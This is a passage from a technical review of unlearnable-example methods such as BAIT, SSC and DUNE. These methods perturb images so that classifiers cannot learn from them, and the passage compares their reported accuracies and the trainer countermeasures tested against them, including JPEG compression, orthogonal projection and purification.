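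On Flowers102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 reached 24.91% accuracy with BAIT, compared with 43.91% to 47.76% with the older methods. The other dataset was a set of 100 ImageNet classes. An ImageNet-pretrained network might have already seen the same pictures without perturbations, which would have made the test unfair, so the researchers pretrained a ResNet-18 on 100 other ImageNet classes instead. It reached 24.22% with BAIT, 37.72% with GUE and at least 51.98% with the other methods.

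BAIT clearly transfers better than competing methods, but accuracy is still about 25 times chance level on both datasets. These tests also have no clean baselines, so we can't tell how much BAIT reduced accuracy. The ImageNet test is easier than it seems in one respect, because a network pretrained on 100 classes has much weaker features than one pretrained on all 1,000. Older methods also worked less well on larger images. In the *SoK* experiments, per-image EMN and TUE protected small datasets well but did worse on a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

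The final transfer test changes the task from classification to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. The usual score is intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Li and colleagues compared BAIT with LSP and with UnSeg, a method made for segmentation, on five classes from the standard Pascal VOC 2012 dataset.

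| Class | Clean | UnSeg | LSP | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 80.9% | 30.5% | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| Bicycle | 35.6% | 16.4% | 50.2% | 49.0% |
| Bird | 84.4% | 58.6% | 63.3% | 60.4% |
| Boat | 65.8% | 19.1% | 46.9% | 44.6% |
| Bottle | 74.7% | 40.4% | 57.1% | 53.5% |

BAIT lowered the score for four classes, but the network segmented bicycles better after training on BAIT's images than on clean ones. The same happened with LSP, so the clean score for bicycles may be unusually low or come from somewhat different training settings. BAIT beats LSP by only one to four points, and LSP is far quicker to compute. There isn't much reason to use BAIT against segmentation when UnSeg exists.

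### A rival answer to pretraining

Wang and colleagues proposed Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC) in 2026 for cases where the trainer freezes the early layers of a pretrained network. They think those layers filter out ordinary perturbations, so they designed SSC to find ones that can get through.

It has a surrogate and a frozen reference network. The surrogate trains on perturbed images with their true labels, but its loss has a second term:

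$$L_{\text{inner}} = \ell\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) + \lambda\, \big\|\text{Gram}(g(x+\delta)) - \text{Gram}(g_{\text{ref}}(x))\big\|^2$$

Here $g$ is the surrogate's early layers, $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference network's early layers, and $\lambda$ weights the second term. Each early layer produces many channels, each mapping where one feature occurs in the image. The Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places, so it describes the image's texture but not where things are. The second term is small when the surrogate's early layers extract the same texture from the perturbed image as the reference network's do from the clean one.

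After a few training steps of this kind, SSC adjusts the perturbation to lower the surrogate's loss for the true label, without using any wrong labels. The published algorithm then restores the surrogate's earlier weights before the next batch, so the surrogate's training doesn't accumulate from batch to batch as it does in BAIT.

In SSC's algorithm, the second term only trains the surrogate, and the perturbation follows the ordinary classification loss, although Wang and colleagues describe the term as a constraint on the perturbation. SSC seems better described as training a surrogate whose early layers ignore unnatural textures, then looking for a perturbation that still works on it.

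The main test used an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with its earliest layers and first block frozen. With SSC, its accuracy was 32.96% on CIFAR-10 and 24.39% on CIFAR-100, compared with 46.88% and 40.66% with the best of seven older methods. SSC also led to the lowest accuracy on three other network designs, although VGG-11 still reached 42.17% on CIFAR-10.

SSC protects less well when the early layers become better filters. As Wang and colleagues gave more influence to the extra early-layer classifiers from their pretraining experiment, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.95% to 55.29% with SSC and from 66.47% to 80.57% with EMN.

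The gap between SSC's 32.96% and BAIT's 14.40% doesn't show that BAIT is the better method, because neither paper tests the other's method and the two trainers behave differently. One trainer updates every weight at a low learning rate and reaches 84.10% on clean images. The other freezes early layers and reaches between 90.54% and 95.37%, depending on which blocks are frozen.

Adjusting for the clean baselines wouldn't solve the problem, as the methods that appear in both papers show. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 and an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18.

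| Method | All weights fine-tuned (Li and colleagues) | Early layers frozen (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| EMN | 61.82% | 65.19% |
| REM | 74.46% | 50.42% |
| GUE | 23.17% | 55.29% |
| BAIT | 14.40% | – |
| SSC | – | 32.96% |

GUE is by far the best of the three older methods in the first column, but REM does better in the second. GUE's accuracy differs by 32 points between the two set-ups, and REM's differs by 24 points in the opposite direction. A method's result in one column is therefore a poor guide to its result in the other. Whether BAIT or SSC is better against frozen layers or full fine-tuning remains unknown, and finding out would require running both methods in both set-ups.

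### Has anyone else tested BAIT?

No independent group appears to have published a rerun of BAIT. *SoK* tests six older methods, and Wang and colleagues test seven. All eight BAIT authors also worked on *FUSE*, but it doesn't compare the two methods. BAIT's code is public, so the lack of a rerun is probably due more to the method being new than to any difficulty in running it.

Reruns of older methods can give very different results. When Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on CIFAR-10 images perturbed with NTGA, its test accuracy was 30.22%. Wang and colleagues got 11.83% with the same method, dataset and network design. That difference is larger than BAIT's advantage over GUE on CIFAR-10, but smaller than its advantage over EMN or TUE on a pretrained ResNet-18.

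### When some of the images are clean

In the experiments so far, every training image was perturbed. Li and colleagues also mixed perturbed and clean CIFAR-10 images in different proportions and fine-tuned the pretrained ResNet-18 on each mixture. For comparison, they trained it on the clean images alone.

| Share of images protected | Clean part alone | Clean part plus BAIT's images |
|---|---|---|
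| 10% | 83.13% | 83.06% |
| 30% | 82.20% | 81.67% |
| 50% | 80.02% | 81.11% |
| 70% | 76.96% | 78.13% |
| 90% | 67.57% | 71.88% |
| 100% | – | 14.40% |

Accuracy declines slowly until 90% of the images are protected, and protecting the last 10% lowers it by another 57 percentage points. The older methods show the same pattern, with accuracy between 74.50% and 82.97% at 90% coverage.

When only some of the training images are protected, the network can fit the protected frogs by their pattern, but it has to learn what a frog looks like to fit the clean ones. It then uses what it learned from the clean images to classify test images, which have no pattern either. The network can ignore what the images show only if every training image has a pattern.

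Liu and colleagues put this into mathematical form. Let $\alpha$ be the share of protected images, $L_c$ the loss on the clean images and $L_u$ the loss on the protected ones. For a small training step of size $\eta$, the clean loss changes by about

$$-\eta\, \nabla L_c \cdot \big[\alpha \nabla L_u + (1-\alpha) \nabla L_c\big]$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the change is $-\eta(1-\alpha)\|\nabla L_c\|^2$. The protected images slow down learning from the clean ones but never reverse it. With 90% coverage, each step makes a tenth of the usual progress. But the full dataset has ten times as many batches per epoch as its clean part, so after the same number of epochs, the network has made about as much progress as it would have made on the clean images alone.

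The right angle between the two gradients is an assumption. Liu and colleagues report that it nearly holds in practice, but even a slight overlap would let the network learn a little from the protected pictures.

This could explain why the mixture does slightly better than the clean part alone when coverage is high. BAIT's images added 4.3 points at 90% coverage. In a similar test of PIL with random starting weights, accuracy was 74.81% with the protected images and 68.78% without them. Still, according to Liu and colleagues, adding 45,000 PIL images to a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 helps less than adding 5,000 clean ones.

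*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports an exception to this rule. Its method perturbs images to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on the data. This error is high when images from different classes are so alike that even a perfect classifier would confuse them. A network trained on the clean half of the data reached 91.16% accuracy, but adding the protected half lowered it to 69.68%. In the formula, the two gradients would have to point in partly opposite directions, so that fitting the protected images undoes some of what the network learns from the clean ones. Mislabelled images have a similar effect.

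The later conference version, *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (2026), presents this as the method's main advantage, since other unlearnable examples lose their effect when clean data is present. BAIT's images are nearly useless to a trainer but don't affect the rest of the dataset, whereas images that lower accuracy below what the clean part alone would give also make other people's pictures less useful for training. This is a stronger deterrent, but it is harder to describe as merely protecting one's own data.

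### One person's pictures

What partial coverage means for an individual depends on whether they share a class with other people.

One person's perturbed cat photographs are a tiny part of what a trainer collects under "cat". When 10% of all images were protected, far more than one person could manage, the network still reached 83.06% accuracy. This is one point less than with a fully clean dataset and almost exactly what it would have reached without the protected pictures. Perturbing pictures therefore has about the same effect on the network's accuracy as withholding them. The owner can show them to friends without helping the trainer much, but can't prevent the trainer from building a good cat classifier.

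Face recognition is more promising, because a system may treat each person as a separate class. If all the available pictures of one person carry that person's pattern, the class is fully covered even when very little of the whole dataset is. Liu and colleagues perturbed a single CIFAR-10 class with PIL and found that accuracy fell mainly for that class, while the others remained largely stable. This makes sense because the network can learn to give that label only when it sees the pattern, and it can learn every other class from clean examples.

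It is hard for a person to perturb every picture of themselves, because friends post photographs, employers put portraits on their websites, and older pictures may have been online for years. These pictures give the trainer clean examples of the class the person wants to protect. In BAIT's CIFAR-10 test, accuracy recovered to 71.88% when one picture in ten was clean. That was about 500 clean pictures per class, more than most people have online, so the figure doesn't carry over directly.

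BAIT would also need pictures of other people, because its outer problem places each pattern on images from other classes. A public collection of faces could supply them. But Li and colleagues didn't test BAIT on faces or with a single protected class, and nobody has measured how many clean photographs of a person would undo the protection.

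## What can a trainer do to learn from the images anyway?

The protector has to commit to a perturbation before the trainer decides how to train. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that this alone prevents poisoning from giving lasting protection against face recognition. BAIT remained effective against most of the countermeasures that Li and colleagues tried, but these were fairly mild. Harsher countermeasures work well against older methods, but there appear to be no published results for them on BAIT.

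### The advantage of moving second

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the contest as a game with many rounds. In each round, people post newly perturbed photos and the trainer collects them. Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but nobody can update the perturbations in photos the trainer has already collected. If the trainer finds a way to learn from everything posted up to round five, they can train on those photos alone and ignore later ones, because a face changes little from year to year. A stronger perturbation in round six then comes too late, so better protection doesn't lead to an arms race.

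Fawkes and LowKey are public tools that perturb photos to mislead face recognition. In tests using pictures of 530 celebrities, when one person perturbed all their photos, a standard network misidentified that person in 55% to 77% of clean test pictures, compared with 8% for unprotected people. A trainer could get around the tools in two ways.

In one approach, the trainer used the public tools to perturb other people's faces, then fine-tuned the network to recognise both the original and the perturbed versions. Errors for protected people then fell to the level of the average user.

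The trainer's other option was to wait for newer models. The first version of Fawkes fooled only the network it had been designed against. An update in April 2021 fooled several more, but failed against MagFace, a face recognition model from March 2021. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a fine-tuned version of CLIP. Switching tools didn't help people who had already posted photos. When half of a person's pictures carried the old Fawkes perturbation and half the new one, the error rate was only 6%, even on a network that the new version fooled completely.

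These systems compare photos using a fixed, pretrained network, whereas BAIT is meant to corrupt a network during training, so the figures don't carry over to BAIT, though the argument about timing does. BAIT's code is public, and a trainer could use it to perturb their own images and practise on them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool with secret randomness for each user might prevent this, but it would do nothing against a trainer who waits.

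### Augmentation and compression

Li and colleagues tested BAIT against three ways of altering training images. Cutout blanks out a random square. CutMix pastes in a piece of another image and mixes the two labels in proportion to the areas. Mixup blends two whole images and their labels. All three take little compute and are common in ordinary training. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 fine-tuned on BAIT's CIFAR-10 images reached 13.69% accuracy with Cutout, 14.58% with CutMix and 21.08% with Mixup, compared with 14.40% without any of them. On clean images it reached 83% to 84% in each case.

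The small effect of these methods isn't surprising. A BAIT pattern covers the whole image, so Cutout leaves plenty of it intact. Mixup blends the patterns in the same proportions as the labels, so a mixture of 70% frog pattern and 30% truck pattern still predicts the mixed label.

JPEG compression is a more serious test. It divides an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a step size, which is larger at lower quality settings. The table shows the pretrained network's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, with GUE for comparison.

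| JPEG quality | Clean images | BAIT | GUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 84.10% | 14.40% | 23.17% |
| 90 | 82.64% | 15.91% | 60.94% |
| 50 | 80.03% | 17.12% | 68.39% |
| 30 | 77.77% | 20.41% | 70.11% |
| 20 | 75.64% | 27.48% | 72.33% |
| 10 | 73.95% | 68.08% | 72.88% |

BAIT withstands compression far better than GUE, which loses most of its effect when images are lightly compressed. But BAIT's protection collapses when compression quality drops from 20 to 10.

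The size of the rounding steps may explain why this happens so suddenly. If every pixel in a block changes by 8, the change has a total length of 64, however it is spread over the block's waves. In JPEG's standard brightness table, 19 of the 64 steps are smaller than that length at quality 20, but only four are at quality 10. When a change is smaller than the step, rounding removes it from some pictures and enlarges it in others, so the pattern is no longer the same across the class.

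JPEG compression at quality 10 is a working countermeasure to BAIT on CIFAR-10, and it takes almost no computation. With it, the network reaches 68.08% accuracy. This is 16 points below what it reaches on clean, uncompressed images, and most of that loss comes from the compression itself. Li and colleagues discount the result because the compression visibly damages the pictures, but that matters little to a trainer who wants accuracy.

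### Holding the early layers still

A trainer with a pretrained network can also freeze part of it, which saves computation. Li and colleagues froze one block at a time and found that freezing the first block raised accuracy sharply for GUE. They take this as a sign that GUE mainly disrupts early features. BAIT's protection remained comparatively effective.

This test doesn't cover everything a trainer might do. Older methods did badly when Wang, Ni and colleagues froze the earliest layers and the first block together. A trainer could go further and freeze everything except the final layer, which is common when data or computing power is limited. No results have been published for BAIT under either arrangement.

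*Flew Over Learning Trap* (2023) proposes a related method, progressive staged training, for networks that learn from unlearnable examples. The method is based on the claim that these networks at first learn from both the image content and the perturbations, until the early layers come to rely on the perturbations and pass them on to the later layers. It adjusts the pace of training from the early layers to the later ones to prevent this. This is consistent with Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' finding that useful features sometimes appear in the first few epochs and then decay. A pretrained network already has good early layers, so for BAIT the method might do little more than partly freeze them.

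### Countermeasures without results for BAIT

From here on, all claims about BAIT are inferences from other methods. Cai and colleagues tested FUSE and four older methods against four stronger countermeasures on CIFAR-10. The table shows the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18. OPS (one-pixel shortcut) can change a single pixel in each image by any amount.

| Training images | No countermeasure | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection | Autoencoder (D-VAE) | Detection-based (AN-SDA) |
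|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66% | 84.99% | 90.16% | 93.29% | 92.76% |
| EMN | 10.16% | 84.80% | 65.17% | 91.42% | 88.01% |
| LSP | 13.54% | 84.59% | 87.99% | 91.20% | 64.34% |
| AR | 11.75% | 83.17% | 13.03% | 91.77% | 80.20% |
| OPS | 15.56% | 11.08% | 87.94% | 88.95% | 78.83% |
| FUSE | 9.41% | 10.80% | 10.50% | 12.23% | 25.07% |

For each of the four older methods, at least one countermeasure restores accuracy to about 89% or more. A trainer with a small set of clean images could try each countermeasure and keep whichever worked best.

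Adversarial training can cancel a perturbation if it changes the training images by an equally large amount, so that the network must learn from something else. It adds several gradient computations to each training step and lowers accuracy on clean data by about ten points. REM and SEM can withstand some adversarial training because their design simulates it, though Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that different training settings were enough to learn from REM's images. BAIT does not simulate adversarial training and keeps its patterns within 8/255, so its response to adversarial training is probably closer to that of EMN and LSP than to that of OPS.

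### Projecting the pattern away

Orthogonal projection is the most direct untested threat to BAIT, because it targets patterns that every image of a class shares. The trainer needs no clean images, no access to the protector's software and no knowledge of how the patterns came about. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed it as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on the perturbed images with their labels. For CIFAR-10, this gives ten weight vectors, each with 3,072 numbers.
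2. Convert these into ten perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same directions, using a standard procedure called QR decomposition. Put them side by side in a matrix $Q$.
3. Measure how much of each image lies along those ten directions, and subtract that part:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

4. Train an ordinary network on the new images.

In a four-pixel example of the subtraction, the clean values are 100, 120, 110 and 130. The class pattern adds 8, −8, 8 and −8, which gives perturbed values of 108, 112, 118 and 122. The pattern's direction, scaled to length one, is (½, −½, ½, −½). The perturbed image has a component of −4 in that direction, and subtracting it leaves 110, 110, 120 and 120. The clean image has a component of −20, and subtracting that leaves the same values. The subtraction therefore removes the pattern along with the part of the clean image that lies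 in the same direction.

The method removes ten of the 3,072 directions in a real image, which lowers accuracy on clean data by only 4.5 points in the table above.

A linear classifier finds class-wise patterns easily because the same perturbation recurs in thousands of images while their content varies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven countermeasures on a dozen older methods in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*. Projection raised accuracy from 17.89% to 89.39% for random noise shared by all images in a class, and from 11.71% to 88.33% for GUE's per-image perturbations. Accuracy reached only 29.45% with AR's perturbations, which are hard for a linear classifier to separate.

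BAIT's patterns are class-wise, with one fixed pattern per label. If the linear classifier's ten weight vectors span the ten patterns, projection removes the patterns exactly. However, the weight vectors are trained to separate the labels and also depend on the content of the images, so their directions may differ from the patterns. This could explain why projection recovered only 65.17% for class-wise EMN. For BAIT, the recovery could be anywhere from partial, like EMN's, to almost complete.

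Projection did not help against FUSE, which Cai and colleagues call class-wise, but that result may not carry over to BAIT. FUSE's published algorithm adds the generator's output for each image without averaging over the class, so its perturbations may vary between images in a way that BAIT's can't.

A trainer can also find a shared pattern by averaging the images. CIFAR-10 pixel values vary between images by roughly 60 on a 0 to 255 scale, so the average over 5,000 frogs has a random error of less than 1. A pattern that changes pixel values by up to 8 would stand out clearly against the average of a similar number of clean frogs. Running either method on BAIT's images would take little computation and reveal more about BAIT's durability than any augmentation test so far.

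### Purifying the images

Other countermeasures try to restore the original images without looking for ten directions. An autoencoder compresses each image into a compact code and reconstructs it, which tends to discard detail that isn't needed for a good reconstruction. D-VAE limits how much information the code can hold and learns a representation of the perturbation for each class. In Cai and colleagues' tests, it restored accuracy to at least 88.95% for all four older methods. Because D-VAE represents the perturbation class by class, it should suit BAIT's patterns well.

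Diffusion purification adds enough random noise to an image to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise, to clean the image. The trainer needs a diffusion model that works on similar images, and the process can also remove real detail. Wang and colleagues tested one such method, ECLIPSE, on the twelve older methods and got at least 82% accuracy for ten of them. The exceptions were OPS at 61.47% and CUDA, which filters each image, at 34.18%. Changes that aren't faint and noise-like are evidently harder to purify. BAIT's patterns are faint by design, so they should be among the easier cases.

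BridgePure, by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), requires the trainer to have some images both with and without protection, which they can get, for example, by submitting their own pictures to a public protection service. The trainer uses these leaked pairs to train a diffusion model that turns protected images into unprotected ones, then applies it to the rest of the data. This works even when the trainer can't see how the service makes its perturbations.

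Removing BAIT's protection would take much less than a diffusion model. BAIT uses the same pattern throughout a class, so a trainer who has one frog picture before and after protection can subtract one from the other to get the frog pattern, then subtract that pattern from every other protected frog picture. Ten such pairs, one per class, would undo the protection of all of CIFAR-10, apart from small rounding errors. Nothing in BAIT's training procedure can prevent this. A protector who reuses BAIT's patterns for new pictures would have to keep every original picture secret.

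### Detecting the perturbations

A trainer who has a mixture of clean and protected images can use a detector to find the protected ones and drop them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a network on photos of 25 people to detect pictures that Fawkes or LowKey had perturbed. On photos of 20 other people, its precision and recall were both 99.8%. A false alarm does little harm because it only discards one clean photo.

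If every picture in the dataset is protected, detecting the protection doesn't by itself let the trainer learn anything from the pictures. That might please someone who wants strangers to leave their data alone. But a trainer who detects the protection knows to try something stronger, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that police might take an interest in people who try to avoid recognition.

BAIT would probably be easy to detect. A linear classifier can fit only about 54% of clean CIFAR-10 training images, so a much better fit on a similar scraped dataset would suggest that images with the same label share a pattern.

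### Searching for harsher augmentations

Cutout and Mixup were designed to improve ordinary training, not to destroy perturbations. UEraser, from 2023, is more aggressive. It makes several strongly distorted copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss. The reasoning is that the perturbation keeps the network's loss on the image low, so a distortion that raises the loss has probably damaged the perturbation.

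Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, replace UEraser's three hand-picked distortions with up to 18, including shearing, colour changes and blurring. Their method, GAA, first trains a surrogate on the protected images until it has absorbed the shortcut. It then freezes the surrogate $f$ and learns a policy $\pi$ for combining the distortions:

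$$\min_{\pi}\; -\ell\big(f(T_\pi(x)), y\big) + \lambda_1 \|\phi(T_\pi(x)) - \phi(x)\|^2 + \lambda_2 \|T_\pi(x) - x\|^2$$

Here $T_\pi(x)$ is the distorted image and $\phi$ denotes the features a pretrained network computes. The first term rewards distortions that raise the surrogate's loss. The other two penalise distortions that change the image's features or pixels too much, because blanking the image would also raise the loss.

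The table shows a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after Dang and colleagues learned a policy on EMN images and applied it to images with several kinds of protection. Random sampling uses the same distortions without a learned policy. SEP makes its perturbations from several snapshots of a surrogate model taken during training.

| Protection | GAA | Random sampling | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
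| EMN | 80.00% | 77.29% | 83.88% |
| SEP | 78.06% | 70.76% | 89.74% |
| DeepConfuse | 70.34% | 90.44% | 89.66% |
| NTGA | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
| AR | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% |

GAA is the newest of the three but never the best. Its policy seems specific to the shortcut it was trained on. When Dang and colleagues learned a new policy on NTGA images, accuracy on NTGA rose from 54.95% to 85.88%, still below UEraser's 90.21%. The poor transfer between methods wouldn't matter much to a trainer facing BAIT, who could learn a policy on BAIT's own images, but the results give little reason to choose GAA over UEraser.

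The amount of training may matter more than the choice of distortions. Wang and colleagues trained for 80 epochs, and UEraser reached only 22.79% on SEP images and 45.83% on AR images. Dang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with a lower learning rate and got almost 90% on both. A protection that looks strong in a short test may therefore fail against longer training.

### Perturbations that withstand removal

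Protectors have responded by building countermeasures into the crafting process. Cai and colleagues found that older perturbations depend heavily on fine detail. They trained networks from random weights on CIFAR-10 images after removing that detail with a low-pass filter. Accuracy was 54.16% with LSP and 52.16% with TUE, compared with 13.54% and 10.03% on unfiltered images. FUSE removes a random band of frequencies at each crafting step, so the remaining frequencies must be enough to mislead the surrogate. Accuracy on filtered FUSE images was 10.13%, but it rose to 57.35% when they left the random removal out of the crafting. FUSE remains vulnerable to JPEG compression at quality 10 combined with the filter, which raised accuracy to 54.56%.

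Another response is a method that, according to Zhang and colleagues, exploits the imperfections left by the trainer's restoration tools, so that cleaning the images doesn't remove the shortcut.

DUNE, the dual-branch method of Wang and colleagues, adds two perturbations to each image. The spatial perturbation is specific to the image and stays within 8/255. The colour perturbation shifts the red, green and blue values by three fixed amounts shared across a class. Both are crafted using five snapshots of a surrogate model, and both push the image towards the class three places further down the class list. The images are released with their true labels, so the method is close to the older class-targeted poisons. Wang and colleagues expect that a countermeasure that removes one perturbation will leave the other in place.

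The table compares DUNE with the range of results for the twelve older methods, again for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. COIN applies random geometric distortions to disrupt filters like CUDA's.

| Countermeasure | DUNE | Twelve older methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.26% | 9.42–31.41% |
| Greyscale | 10.18% | 9.66–89.52% |
| Orthogonal projection | 12.81% | 12.58–89.73% |
| COIN | 19.21% | 18.82–81.56% |
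| UEraser | 19.55% | 22.79–90.23% |
| Adversarial training | 24.96% | 32.43–84.72% |
| JPEG | 28.88% | 43.31–81.58% |
| Diffusion purification (ECLIPSE) | 57.49% | 34.18–87.22% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the average accuracy over all eight rows, which is 23.29% for DUNE and at least 39.58% for every older method. But a trainer can pick the best countermeasure, which gives 57.49% for DUNE, or combine several. Normalising each image's colour channels and then applying JPEG compression raised accuracy on DUNE's images to 67.97%. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, UEraser alone raised it from 6.78% to 49.22%.

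DUNE can also change images more than its competitors can, because its colour shift comes on top of the 8/255 limit and only measures of visual similarity constrain it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of DUNE's robustness comes from using two kinds of perturbation and how much from changing the images more.

Zhang and colleagues propose judging protection by how much extra data, computation or access a trainer needs to recover a useful model, which is a better standard than the average in the table. By that standard, DUNE makes a trainer work harder than most older methods do. But the main tests of DUNE and FUSE against these countermeasures used networks that started from random weights, whereas BAIT's tests used pretrained ones. No method has yet been shown to withstand pretraining and strong countermeasures together.

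### What a certificate covers

These results come from testing particular countermeasures, so an untried one could do better. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, NDSS 2025) instead proves an upper limit on accuracy. Its method, PUE, makes many copies of a surrogate trained on the protected images, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and scores each copy on clean images. The proof extends the results to other weights near the surrogate's.

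Suppose the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and we want a guarantee for a fraction $q$ of noisy copies even if someone first moves the surrogate's weights by a distance of up to $\eta$. It is enough to check that a larger fraction of the original noisy copies stays below the accuracy limit:

$$q' = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \eta/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. For $q = 0.9$ and $\eta = \sigma$, this gives $q' = 0.989$. If 98.9% of noisy copies score at most 15%, then at least 90% will still score at most 15% after any such move. In practice, the fractions come from a finite sample, so the limit also carries a small statistical uncertainty.

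This guarantee addresses a real worry, because small changes to the weights of a poisoned network can sometimes restore its accuracy. But it covers only models near one surrogate. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a typical noise vector is over 3,000 times as long as a move of length $\sigma$. The guarantee also covers random noise, whereas a trainer reaches particular weights on purpose. It does not limit a trainer who starts from other pretrained weights, uses another network or cleans the images first.

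In tests by Cai and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on PUE's CIFAR-100 images reached 2.62% accuracy. Training on low-pass filtered versions of those images raised this to 56.23%, not far below the 63.20% from filtered clean images. PUE's certificate remains valid because it covers only a region of weights, and training on filtered images can lead to weights far outside that region.

A certificate against every possible trainer is probably impossible as long as the perturbations have to be invisible. A protected picture still contains the information people use to recognise the frog in it, so a future model as insensitive to faint patterns as people are could learn from it.
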